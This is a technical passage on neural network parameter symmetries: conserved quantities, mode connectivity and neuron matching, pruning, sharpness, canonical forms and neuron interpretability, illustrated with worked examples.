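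In one experiment, networks with 392 parameters were trained on MNIST with weight decay, and the lowest penalty among equivalent weight settings was calculated for each. None of the networks had reached this minimum, so each had infinitely many equivalent settings with a lower penalty. Weight decay favors balanced neurons, but a trained network may not have them.

### Symmetries that conserve nothing

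A continuous symmetry gives a direction of motion at every parameter setting. For rescaling, this direction is (w, b, −v), the gradient of half the imbalance. Nguyen and Montúfar proved in September 2026 that, for networks with smooth activation functions, every conserved quantity comes from a symmetry, but a symmetry yields a conserved quantity only if its direction is the gradient of some function.

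Rotations fail this test because a function whose gradient pointed along the rotation would increase throughout a full turn, yet a full turn returns the weights to where they started. In a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, one can blend the hidden neurons with any invertible 2 × 2 matrix. This gives four independent symmetry directions but only three conserved quantities, which are the two neurons' imbalances and w₁·w₂ − v₁·v₂. Rotating the two neurons into each other gives no fourth quantity.

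As a result, the starting weights may not determine which equivalent setting training reaches. Nguyen and Montúfar illustrate this with networks that learn to multiply their input by a constant. With one hidden neuron, the output is vwx, and the imbalance w² − v² determines the final weights. If the constant is 6 and training starts from w = 2 and v = 1, the final weights must satisfy w² − v² = 3 and vw = 6, so w ≈ 2.77 and v ≈ 2.16. With two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, the conserved quantities determine how much each layer stretches its inputs but allow any rotation or reflection of the hidden neurons.

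Attention also has fewer conserved quantities than symmetry directions. An attention layer without rotary position encoding conserves QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OOᵀ for every head. (In grouped-query attention, the query and output terms are summed over each group.) These matrices are symmetric, so for a head of width 128 each has 8,256 independent entries, compared with 16,384 symmetry directions. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that there are no other independent conserved quantities near parameter settings where the matrices have full rank and the products QKᵀ are distinct.

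They also tracked the matrices in a six-layer language model they trained on Shakespeare's plays for 20,000 steps of gradient descent on small random batches, without weight decay. For comparison, they tracked sums such as QᵀQ + KᵀK, which training does not conserve. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, especially for queries and keys. For values and outputs, two of the layers followed this pattern only for the first 5,000 steps.

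ReLU is not smooth, but Gegenfurtner and colleagues found further conserved quantities in ReLU networks that hold in only part of parameter space. One example involves the always-on neurons p = ReLU(2a + b + 1) and q = ReLU(a + 3b + 1) with outgoing weights v and u. Because one can blend them like linear neurons, gradient flow conserves

2·1 + 1·3 + 1·1 − vu = 6 − vu

along with each neuron's own imbalance. This is true only as long as both neurons' incoming weights and biases remain positive.

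The freedom to move an invisible fold gives no such quantity. Moving the fold by t adds t to a first-layer bias and subtracts tw from a second-layer bias, where w is the weight between the two neurons. No function can have a gradient that points in this direction. It could not depend on w, because w does not move, but it would have to change with the second-layer bias at the rate −w, which does depend on w.

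| Symmetry | Conserved under gradient flow |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | ‖w‖² + b² − ‖v‖² |
| Rescaling a neuron that computes zʳ | ‖w‖² + b² − r‖v‖² |
| Inserting an invertible matrix between queries and keys | QᵀQ − KᵀK |
| Blending two always-on ReLU neurons | w₁·w₂ + b₁b₂ − v₁·v₂, while both stay always on |
| Moving an invisible fold | Nothing |
| Permutation, sign flips | Nothing |

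### Order and signs

Reordering a network's neurons before training produces the same trained network with its neurons in the new order, and the usual random starting weights make every order equally likely. Independent runs therefore end at different members of an orbit even when they learn the same features, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. The tenth neuron of one network has no special relation to the tenth neuron of another. Signs in a tanh network are also arbitrary if the starting distribution is symmetric around zero.

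Permutation symmetry constrains training in one respect. If two neurons in a layer start with identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. The weights for which the two neurons match therefore form a set that gradient flow cannot leave. In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) prove that, in typical networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function such as tanh, symmetries account for all the sets that confine gradient flow regardless of the data and the loss. Gradient flow with smooth functions is reversible, so it also cannot enter such a set from outside in finite time. Neurons that start out different may therefore become more alike during training, but they never become identical.

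A common way to choose a canonical representative is to sort the neurons by size. Laurent and colleagues tested the stability of this order by sorting neurons by their largest weight after each training step. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, the order changed a lot while the learning rate was high, then settled. A neuron's place in the order can therefore change without it swapping roles with another neuron.

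### Barriers between trained networks

Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, and looked for signs that different training runs reach the same equivalence class. They measured how much the predictions of pairs of networks diverged on test images. The divergence hardly varied from pair to pair, and they found no sign that any two networks had learned nearly the same function.

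Other researchers have tested a weaker kind of agreement called linear mode connectivity. Two trained networks have this property if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Tran, Bui and colleagues define the loss barrier between settings θ_A and θ_B as the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) − tL(θ_A) − (1 − t)L(θ_B)

Here L is the loss, and the barrier is how far L rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends.

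Two weight settings can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them, so a barrier is not evidence that two networks compute different functions. Halfway between the small network and its swapped copy, both neurons have incoming weight 2, bias 0.5 and outgoing weight 0.5. This halfway network computes ReLU(2x + 0.5), which is 2.5 at x = 1, although the original networks both output 1. Averaging the small network's weights with those of a copy whose first neuron has been rescaled by 10 gives an output of 9.1 at the same input.

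In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutations account for most of these barriers. They proposed that reordering the neurons of networks trained from different starting weights would place all the networks in a single low-loss region that is approximately convex. In a convex region, the straight line between any two points stays inside the region.

### Matching neurons

To test the conjecture, one needs to find a good order among n! possibilities. *Git Re-Basin*, which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa released in 2022, introduced three methods, which Tran, Bui and colleagues summarize:

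- Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same data.
- Weight matching pairs neurons with similar weights and needs no data.
- The third method searches for an order that lowers the loss of the interpolated network.

All three methods rely on solving the linear assignment problem, the problem of finding the best one-to-one pairing given a score for every possible pair. A standard algorithm solves it in time proportional to n³.

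The small network and its swapped copy show how weight matching works. The original has neurons (3, −1, 2) and (1, 2, −1), written as incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, and the copy has them in the opposite order. The score of a pair is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Pairing neurons by position gives −1 for each pair, or −2 in total. Pairing them crosswise gives 14 + 6 = 20, so the algorithm swaps the copy's neurons back and the barrier disappears. In deeper networks, the best neuron order for one layer depends on the order in neighboring layers, so the algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly.

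Git Re-Basin supported the conjecture only for some networks. According to *BUMP* (2026), it removed barriers only in networks that used LayerNorm and were 16 to 32 times wider than the standard version. Jordan and colleagues later extended the result to networks with batch normalization, which adjusts activations using averages over a batch of data, and to networks without normalization.

### Aligning transformers

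Aligning two transformers involves more symmetries than the order of their neurons. For example, invertible matrices can transform the weights inside an attention head without changing its output. Tran, Bui and colleagues first match heads by their products QKᵀ and VO, which these matrices leave unchanged. They then search for the matrices that bring the weights of each matched pair closest together.

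They tested the method on six-layer transformers with four heads per layer, retraining only the first attention layer from new random weights. Reordering the heads alone left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier, depending on the task and position encoding. Aligning the matrices inside the heads as well left only 7% to 12%. Most of the barrier in these networks therefore came from continuous symmetries that a search over permutations would miss.

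When Tran, Bui and colleagues retrained only the attention layers, the aligned networks were connected even on large datasets. When they retrained the entire network, the aligned networks were connected only on small datasets. Barriers remained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on three large text collections, even after they tried many head orders and random starts. They caution that these barriers do not rule out a low-loss line, because no method can certify that an alignment is the best possible.

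Li and Shen obtained much lower barriers for large models in June 2026. They start with weight matching:

1. Find the rotation of the residual stream that brings the two models' weights closest together.
2. Match the attention heads through their products QKᵀ and VO, and align the matrices inside each head.
3. Match the neurons of the feedforward blocks.

Li and Shen then keep the order of heads and neurons fixed and train the continuous changes to minimize the loss of the interpolated network. They change both models, whereas earlier methods changed only one. For language models with 160 million parameters, the barrier on Wikipedia text was close to zero. A large image classifier stayed above 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the entire line, and language models with billions of parameters had only small barriers.

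The two studies used different models and training, so comparing them does not isolate the cause of the improvement. But Tran, Bui and colleagues did not rotate the residual stream or train their alignment on the loss of the interpolated network, so their remaining barriers may come from the alignment method rather than the trained models.

### Networks with fewer symmetries

Another way to test how much symmetries matter is to remove them before training. Lim and Putterman (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, introduced two ways of building networks with fewer symmetries. One, described by Bürgin and colleagues, fixes some of each neuron's weights at random values and trains the rest. The fixed weights are in different places for each neuron but are the same in every run.

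For example, suppose the architecture fixes the first neuron's incoming weight at 3 and the second neuron's bias at 2. The small network 2 ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(x + 2) still fits these constraints, but the copy with its neurons swapped does not, because its first neuron would have an incoming weight of 1. Rescaling either neuron would also violate the constraints, because it would change that neuron's fixed value.

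Lim and Putterman found that independently trained networks designed to have fewer symmetries were linearly connected without any alignment. The runs started from different random values for the trainable weights, so this result supports the view that symmetries cause much of the barrier between ordinary networks. Bayesian training, which estimates a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting, was also faster and more effective in the networks with fewer symmetries.

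Removing exact symmetries does not always have this effect because, as Bürgin and colleagues explain, a symmetry removed from the architecture can survive on the data. For example, if one neuron can use only the input x₁ and another only x₂, swapping them changes the network's function. But if x₂ = x₁ throughout the data, either neuron can take either role.

If instead x₂ = 0.1x₁, either neuron can still compute 3x₁ − 1 or x₁ + 2, but the second needs an incoming weight ten times as large to compute the same function. If the second neuron computes x₁ + 2, the two neurons' incoming weights are 3 and 10, and their squares sum to 109. If it computes 3x₁ − 1, the weights are 1 and 30, and their squares sum to 901. Weight decay favors the first assignment, so different runs are more likely to give each neuron the same role. Bürgin and colleagues call this consistency "neuron identifiability",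 which is different from the identifiability of a parameter setting.

### Low barriers without shared neurons

Two networks can have no barrier between them even if they compute different functions and share no working neurons. Consider

f_A(x) = 1·ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(−x)

f_B(x) = 0·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(−x)

Both networks have the same incoming weights, so interpolating between them changes only the outgoing weights and gives t ReLU(x) + (1 − t) ReLU(−x), the weighted average of the two functions. For common losses such as squared error, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses, so the barrier is zero. Yet f_A and f_B agree only at x = 0, and each neuron contributes to only one of them.

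The same construction works for any two networks with one hidden layer if each has enough spare neurons, meaning neurons whose outgoing weights are zero. It pairs each working neuron with a spare neuron in the other network and copies the working neuron's incoming weights and bias to the spare one. This leaves both functions unchanged and removes the barrier. With enough extra width, even networks that have little in common can therefore be connected, which matters for results on networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual.

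*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies low barriers between pretrained models as cases where the two models' computations run almost independently inside the merged network. A low barrier after alignment therefore shows that two solutions are compatible, but finding out whether their matched neurons do the same job requires comparing the neurons themselves.

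## Which statements about weights survive a function-preserving rewrite

If two parameter settings compute the same function, a statement that is true of one and false of the other cannot describe that function. We can therefore test a claim about weights by rewriting the network with a symmetry and checking whether the claim is still true. For example, "the first neuron's incoming weight is larger than its outgoing weight" is true of 2 ReLU(3x − 1) but false of 20 ReLU(0.3x − 0.1), which is the same neuron rescaled. At an identifiable setting, the standard symmetries produce every other setting that computes the same function, so the function determines whether a claim that passes the test for all of them is true, though the claim may still be unimportant.

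### Common readings of weights

The table shows the results of the test for the standard symmetries of ReLU and tanh networks, and for the function-preserving changes inside an attention layer without rotary position encoding. In every row except the first, we assume that we keep track of each neuron or head when the order changes.

| Subject of the statement | ReLU | tanh | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
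| Index of a neuron or head | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Size of a weight | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Sign of a weight | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Whether a weight is zero | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Ratio of two incoming weights of a neuron | Survives in the first hidden layer only | Survives, but only up to sign after the first hidden layer | Fails |
| Incoming weight times outgoing weight | Survives with one hidden layer | Survives, but only up to sign in deeper networks | Fails for single entries; the matrix VO survives |
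| Sum over all paths from one input to one output | Survives | Survives | Survives as an entry of QKᵀ or VO |
| Query-key product QKᵀ | Not applicable | Not applicable | Survives changes inside the layer |

The entries that depend on depth are the least obvious. A weight w between two hidden neurons is outgoing for the first and incoming for the second, so rescaling the first by λ and the second by μ changes the weight to μw/λ. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(2a + 3b), where a and b are first-layer outputs. It appears to depend more on b than on a. But rescaling the neuron that computes b by 10 changes the weights to 2 and 0.3, so the second-layer neuron now appears to depend more on a. This cannot happen in the first hidden layer, because the scale of the inputs is fixed.

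Multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight cancels that neuron's scale, but not the scales of any hidden neurons at the other ends of those weights. To cancel every scale, the product has to follow a path from an input or a bias to an output, like the path products that Stock and Gribonval (2021) use in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*. Sign flips in tanh networks also leave path products unchanged, since flipping a neuron changes the sign of two factors in every path product through it. Permutations only reorder the path products, so their sum between a given input and output stays the same.

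With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, this sum equals the function's gradient far out in a typical direction u plus its gradient far out in the opposite direction. Far out along u, only the neurons with wᵢ·u > 0 are on, so the gradient is the sum of their vectors vᵢwᵢ. Far out along −u, the gradient is the sum of the remaining vectors. The function therefore determines the full sum, even if the network has redundant neurons. For example, 2 ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(x + 2) has slope 0 at the far left and 5 at the far right, and its two paths from the input have products 6 and −1, which also add up to 5.

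An entry of QKᵀ is a sum of the same kind, taken over the coordinates of the attention head. In the earlier numerical example, changing the matrices turns one entry from 1×2 + 2×1 into 4×1 + 3×0, which changes the individual terms but leaves their sum at 4.

A large network has too many path products to list, about 10⁵³ for ResNet-18 according to *Path-conditioned training* (2026). Path products also depend on one another. For example, a single neuron with two inputs and two outputs has four path products, and if none is zero, any three determine the fourth (*Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks*, 2019). Still, the sum of the absolute values of all path products is easy to compute by replacing every weight and bias with its absolute value and setting every input to 1. The small network then gives 2 × (3 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 2) = 11, the sum of the absolute values 6, 2, 1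 and 2.

Two networks with the same path products can still compute different functions. Flipping the sign of every weight into and out of the first ReLU neuron preserves every path product but changes the function. A quantity can therefore be unchanged by the symmetries without determining the function.

### Magnitude pruning

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. Magnitude pruning, a common version, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, so it relies on a property that a function-preserving rewrite can change in ReLU networks.

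In the small network, the weights smallest in magnitude are the second neuron's, 1 and −1. If pruning removes the outgoing weight, −1, the network becomes 2 ReLU(3x − 1), whose output at x = 1 is 4. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 before pruning gives 0.2 ReLU(30x − 10) − ReLU(x + 2), which is the same function as the original network. The smallest weight is now 0.2, and removing it leaves −ReLU(x + 2), whose output at x = 1 is −3. Pruning therefore keeps a different neuron in each network, even though the two computed the same function beforehand.

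Ranking neurons by a product of incoming and outgoing weights avoids this problem. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) uses such a ranking for networks with one hidden layer. The products here are 6 and −1 in every rescaled copy, so the second neuron is always removed first.

The same problem affects rankings of neurons by output variance across the data. On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the first neuron's output has variance 4.22 and the second's has 0.67, but rescaling the second by 10 raises its variance to 67. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that multiplying the variance by the squared length of the outgoing weights removes the effect of a neuron's own scale. If those weights lead to another hidden layer, the result still depends on the scales of the neurons there.

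Path products give a criterion for single weights that works at any depth. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, prove that if no weight or bias has opposite signs in two ReLU networks, their outputs at x differ by at most

max(1, largest |xᵢ|) × (sum of the absolute differences between their path products)

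The condition on signs is necessary, as the flipped neuron above shows. Pruning always meets the condition, because it only sets weights to zero.

Each weight's pruning score is then the total size of the path products that run through it. In the small network, the incoming and outgoing weights score 6 and 8 for the first neuron, and 1 and 3 for the second. Removing the lowest-scoring weight, the second neuron's incoming weight, leaves 2 ReLU(3x − 1) − 2. At x = 1 this outputs 2 instead of 1, an error equal to the bound. Gonon and colleagues found that random rescaling made magnitude pruning choose different weights and lowered the accuracy of the pruned network, but had no effect on pruning by path products.

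### Sharp and flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if moving the weights a little barely raises the loss, and sharp if it raises the loss a lot. Many researchers have proposed that networks at flat minima generalize better, meaning they perform better on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses rescaling to show that several standard measures of flatness can change while the network's function stays the same.

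One such measure is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along every parameter. Suppose the training inputs are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −3, the targets are the small network's own outputs, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The loss is then zero, so the trace is the average squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, which is 20.4. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 raises the trace to 589, although the two networks make identical predictions on all data.

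Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, unless all the curvatures there are zero. In deep networks, rescaling can do this to many curvatures at once. But it cannot always make a minimum arbitrarily flat. In the example, no rescaling brings the trace below about 19.3.

Other definitions of flatness fail in different ways. One uses the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance ε. With λ = 0.001, the first neuron has incoming weight 0.003 and bias −0.001, so a move of about 0.003 can switch it off entirely. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for a version of this definition that tests only random directions. Another definition uses the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays low. For ReLU networks, this volume is infinite at every minimum where the network computes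 a nonconstant function, so all such minima count as equally flat.

These results show that flatness by these measures cannot alone explain good generalization, because a sharp network can generalize equally well. They do not refute the observation that networks often generalize better when training ends at flat minima.

Several later measures do not change under rescaling. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. A 1% change to the weight 3 and a 1% change to its rescaled copy 30 lead to equivalent networks, so the loss rises by the same amount. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that some earlier proposals worked only if every neuron in a layer had the same scale factor. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that its measure is invariant when each neuron has its own factor.

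A more general approach defines flatness on the set of orbits, where each orbit counts as a single point. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) does this for networks that fit their training data exactly. If small deviations from such a solution do not grow on average in one training step, the trace on the set of orbits is at most 2B/η, where B is the number of examples per step and η is the learning rate. In a test with ten hidden neurons and 27 combinations of B and η, all 11 stable combinations satisfied the bound. Under further assumptions, a small trace implies that the outputs change slowly with the inputs, which limits the error on new data.

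Even after the symmetries are removed, flatness depends on how distance between orbits is measured. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) defines this distance by changes in the network's outputs on the training data. This separates directions that are flat because of a symmetry from those in which the function itself is insensitive to changes in the weights, but it makes the measure depend on the data.

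An invariant measure may still predict generalization poorly. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested versions of adaptive sharpness on image and language models, mostly transformers. These measures did not correlate well with generalization, but they did correlate with training choices such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper minima performed better on data unlike the training data.

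### Robustness within a distance in weight space

Some guarantees for deployed models also depend on distances between weights. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what to change to get a different decision, such as how much more income would get a loan approved. If the lender updates the model, the advice may no longer work. One such guarantee is that the advice works for every network whose parameters are within a distance δ of the current ones.

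Suppose the small network approves an applicant if its output is positive, and the advice is to reach x = 1, where the output is 1. If every weight and bias can change by up to 0.05, the lowest possible output at x = 1 is 0.40, so the advice is robust. Rescaling the first neuron by 100 gives 0.02 ReLU(300x − 100) and leaves the function unchanged. But reducing the neuron's outgoing weight by 0.02 now removes it and lowers the output at x = 1 to −3, so the advice is no longer robust to changes of up to 0.05.

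Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, prove that choosing another radius does not always help. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer, inputs between −1 and 1, and a negative output bias, and they require two things of δ:

1. It must be smaller than the total size S of the outgoing weights. Otherwise the certified set includes a network whose outgoing weights are all zero, which rejects everyone.
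2. It must be large enough that changes within each layer can alter the output by more than some amount γ. Otherwise the guarantee ignores realistic updates to that layer.

Rescaling every hidden neuron by α reduces the total outgoing size to S/α, so the first requirement becomes δ < S/α. Changes of size δ in the first layer can then alter the output by at most 2δ(S/α + δ), which is less than 4S²/α². If S = 3 and γ = 0.01, the output change is too small to meet the second requirement once α reaches 60, so no radius δ meets both requirements.

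The original certificate still holds for the networks it covers, but the functions those networks compute depend on which weights were used to represent the original function. The scale of the weights also caused practical difficulties. To tune a method of this type, Turbal and colleagues searched radii from 0.2 to 3 for linear models but from 0.002 to 0.1 for neural networks.

Their own method covers changes to the last layer that raise the loss by at most a fixed amount, according to a quadratic approximation. Rescaling the hidden neurons changes the last layer's weights and the curvature of the loss in ways that cancel, so the allowed changes produce the same functions as before. The cancellation is exact except for a small term they add to keep the curvature matrix invertible.

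A set of nearby parameter settings is also a poor model of retraining, which can produce parameters far from the original ones. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested advice that was certified to stay valid under small parameter changes, and found that it stayed valid for 97.9% to 99.2% of retrained and redesigned models. The certificate does not guarantee this result, and a different way of retraining could give a much lower figure.

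### Canonical representatives

One can first rewrite the network in a standard form instead of testing each statement. For a ReLU network, a common method is to go through the layers from input to output, dividing each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of the incoming weight vector and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number, and then to sort the neurons in each layer. For a tanh network, the method fixes signs instead of scales, for instance by making each neuron's first nonzero incoming weight positive.

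Every rescaled copy of the small network becomes 6 ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x + 2). Statements about the sizes of these weights pass the test because the weights are now invariants. For example, the 6 is the change of slope at x = 1/3.

*Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) chooses a different representative, the rescaled copy with the smallest weights overall. If size is measured by the sum of squares, including biases, this is the balanced copy that weight decay favors, in which the first neuron's outgoing weight is 2.515 rather than 6. A weight's size, such as 6 or 2.515, is therefore meaningful only alongside the rule used to choose the copy.

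Dividing a neuron's incoming weights by their length fails when those weights are all zero, because the length is zero. Minimizing the sum of squared weights fails when a neuron has nonzero incoming weights but all its outgoing weights are zero, because the sum keeps falling as the incoming weights shrink and no rescaled copy reaches the minimum. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* therefore assumes that every hidden neuron connects to at least one input and one output.

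Laurent and colleagues sort neurons by their first parameter, which causes a different problem when those parameters are equal or nearly equal. In the small network, both first parameters equal 1 after normalization, so breaking the tie requires a second number. In a larger network, two neurons might have first parameters 0.600 and 0.601. A tiny change can reverse their order, and then all their other parameters trade places in the sorted list.

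Every sorting rule has such jumps if each neuron has at least two parameters. If two neurons, represented as points in a plane, move half a turn around each other, each ends where the other began. Under a rule without jumps, the same neuron would stay first throughout the motion. But the final pair of points is the same as the initial pair, so the rule would have to order that pair in two different ways. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) studies this obstacle for symmetries in general.

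*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) instead matches every network's neurons to those of one reference network. This removes differences in scale exactly but differences in neuron order only approximately, because the matching algorithms do not always find the best order in deep networks.

A canonical form also represents only one orbit. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat orbits and classes of equivalent weights as the same thing, which is correct only for identifiable weight settings. If a setting has hidden symmetries, normalizing and sorting two members of its equivalence class can give different results. Two networks with different canonical forms may therefore still compute the same function, although networks with matching forms always do.

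Removing the symmetries can also discard useful information. In *Symmetries in Weight Space Learning*, Kiwitt, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2025) show that when a model takes another network's weights as input, whether to remove redundant weight settings depends on what the model has to predict. For example, a neuron's scale does not affect the network's function but affects how gradient descent will change that function, as Nurisso and colleagues showed for outgoing weights that cannot change sign.

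### Are these only changes of names and units?

One might object that this should not trouble a careful reader. Permutation renames neurons, and rescaling changes the units of their outputs. A length is meaningful whether it is given in meters or feet, and someone who compares only ratios and complete products will make no mistakes.

This is a good defense for irreducible tanh networks, where only order and signs are free, and for identifiable ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Hidden symmetries are harder to dismiss, because they change properties that survive in the table:

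- **Sign.** In Ramakrishnan's pair of three-neuron networks, a neuron that switches on when x + y is large in one network switches on when x + y is small in the other.
- **Zeros.** The always-on neurons p = ReLU(2a + b + 1) and q = ReLU(a + 3b + 1) can blend. Replacing p with p − q/3 gives a neuron that does not use b at all.
- **Ratios.** In the network with an invisible fold, the first neuron responds to x alone in one form and to x − y in an equivalent form.

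These descriptions differ in which inputs a neuron uses or when it is on, so no choice of units relates them. The first and third examples need special weights or a particular pattern of signs. Such patterns are rare in wide networks with two hidden layers, so the objection is still reasonable for most random weight settings of those networks. But an experiment by Shahverdi and colleagues provides evidence that training sometimes favors special weights. In a GELU network they trained to reproduce images, many first-layer neurons had a partner with approximately opposite incoming weights. Such pairs can pass a linear signal through the layer, and several exactly opposite pairs could blend as linear neurons do.

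Attention is a more common exception because it does not require special weights. A function-preserving rewrite can mix the query coordinates with any invertible matrix, so a single coordinate has no fixed meaning, even up to rescaling. Rotary encoding limits the mixing to pairs of coordinates, so the rewrite preserves whether both coordinates in a pair are zero.

Even the entries of QKᵀ change when the residual stream rotates. The matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, stay the same. The attention scores between actual tokens also stay the same, because the token vectors rotate too. As with path products, a statement survives if it begins and ends with something that a function-preserving rewrite cannot change.

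### When a symmetric function implies symmetric layers

Uniqueness sometimes lets us infer a property of the weights from the function alone. For example, by Shahverdi and colleagues' January 2026 theorem, a symmetry of an identifiable network's function also appears in each layer. The proof carries the symmetry from one layer to the next, which can be illustrated with mirrored images.

Let S be the matrix that mirrors an image from left to right, and suppose f(Sx) = f(x) for every image x. Replacing the first weight matrix W₁ with W₁S gives another parameter setting for the same function. If the original setting is identifiable, the new one lies in its orbit. For tanh, this means that some matrix P₁, which reorders neurons and flips signs, satisfies

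W₁S = P₁W₁ and b₁ = P₁b₁

Mirroring the image therefore has the same effect on the first layer as applying P₁ to its neurons. The second weight matrix did not change, so W₂P₁ = P₂W₂ for some matrix P₂ of the same kind, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. The argument also holds if the output is an image that should mirror along with the input.

The conclusion survives a function-preserving rewrite, which changes the labels of the neurons that swap places but not the number of pairs that swap. The theorem does not predict that number and does not cover networks with residual connections.

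The assumption of identifiability is necessary because without it, a function can have a symmetry that the layer lacks. The network ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1 computes x and needs both neurons to do so. Reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, but it also moves the point where both neurons switch on or off from x = 1 to x = −1. Permuting or rescaling the neurons cannot move that point.

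To see whether trained networks follow the theorem approximately, Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR10 photographs, either to reproduce the images or to classify them. In the second half of training, they penalized outputs that did not respond correctly to mirroring, but they placed no constraint on individual layers. They then looked for the linear map that best predicts a layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original. The table gives the median relative error on random inputs:

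| Task | Activation | After the first activation | After the second weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing images | tanh | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Reproducing images | GELU | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Classifying images | tanh | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| Classifying images | GELU | 0.19 | 0.064 |

With tanh, most first-layer neurons were either symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its signs reversed, as the theorem predicts. With GELU, the first layer followed the symmetry much less closely. The symmetry errors fell after the second weight matrix, which can combine a neuron with its sign-reversed counterpart to recover a linear signal. In a network with eight attention heads, mirroring an image mirrored most heads' attention patterns, while two heads swapped theirs.

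## Experiments on interpreting neurons, representations and weights

Researchers can interpret a trained network by studying its individual neurons, the activity of a whole layer, or its weights. Rewriting the network without changing its function can alter all three. Experiments show how much each method's results depend on which equivalent version of the network is studied, and which directions training favors when several would give the same function.

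### Why ReLU makes single neurons special

The activities of a layer's neurons on one input form a vector with one coordinate per neuron. The next layer takes weighted sums of these coordinates, so it can use the sum of two neurons' activities as easily as either activity alone. It is therefore not obvious why researchers should study individual neurons rather than other directions in the same space.

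Godfrey and colleagues give a reason based on symmetry. In a ReLU layer, permutation and positive rescaling map each neuron's axis to a neuron's axis, but rescaling can change any other direction. For example, rescaling the first of two neurons by λ turns (1, 1) into (λ, 1), which points in a different direction for each λ. A finite set of directions can therefore be preserved by all the standard symmetries only if they all lie along axes. In a linear layer, any invertible matrix is a symmetry, so no direction is special.

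In interpretability research, a "privileged basis" is a set of directions that a network's architecture treats differently from others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that a privileged basis makes features more likely to align with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

If this reasoning is right, neurons should be easier to interpret than random directions only in layers with a suitable activation function. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with network dissection, a method that measures how well a unit's activity matches one of a set of predefined visual concepts. They rotated a layer's activity vectors step by step away from the neuron axes and counted how many of the new coordinates still matched a concept. All three networks were image classifiers trained on ImageNet:

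| Network | ReLU after the measured layer | Share of interpretable units as the basis rotates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
| ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU | No | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

The two versions of ResNet-50 make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the ReLU, and their results match the theory's prediction. The theory does not explain the rise in ConvNeXt, since neurons should be no harder to interpret than random directions when there is no privileged basis. Both networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units in every basis.

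Retraining experiments support the same conclusion without relying on human concepts. Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network lost much less accuracy after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated and froze one layer after another in a network with 92% accuracy, retraining the remaining layers each time. Its final accuracy was about the same as that of a network whose frozen layers had random weights. In a linear network, the next layer could have reversed each rotation exactly.

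### Do different runs find the same neurons?

Even if neurons matter within a network, separate training runs may produce different neurons. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers from different random starts, at up to 32 times the standard width. They matched the neurons of each pair as well as possible and measured how strongly the matched neurons correlated.

The loss barrier between the matched networks shrank as width increased, as in earlier studies, but the correlation hardly changed and stayed far from 1. At all but the smallest widths, the neurons of two trained networks were less similar than those of two networks with random weights. Brown and colleagues also averaged a trained network with a random one, and found that this too harmed performance less in wider networks. Wide networks seem robust to averaging because the other network's weights act like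 noise, so a low barrier between two wide networks is weak evidence that they share neurons.

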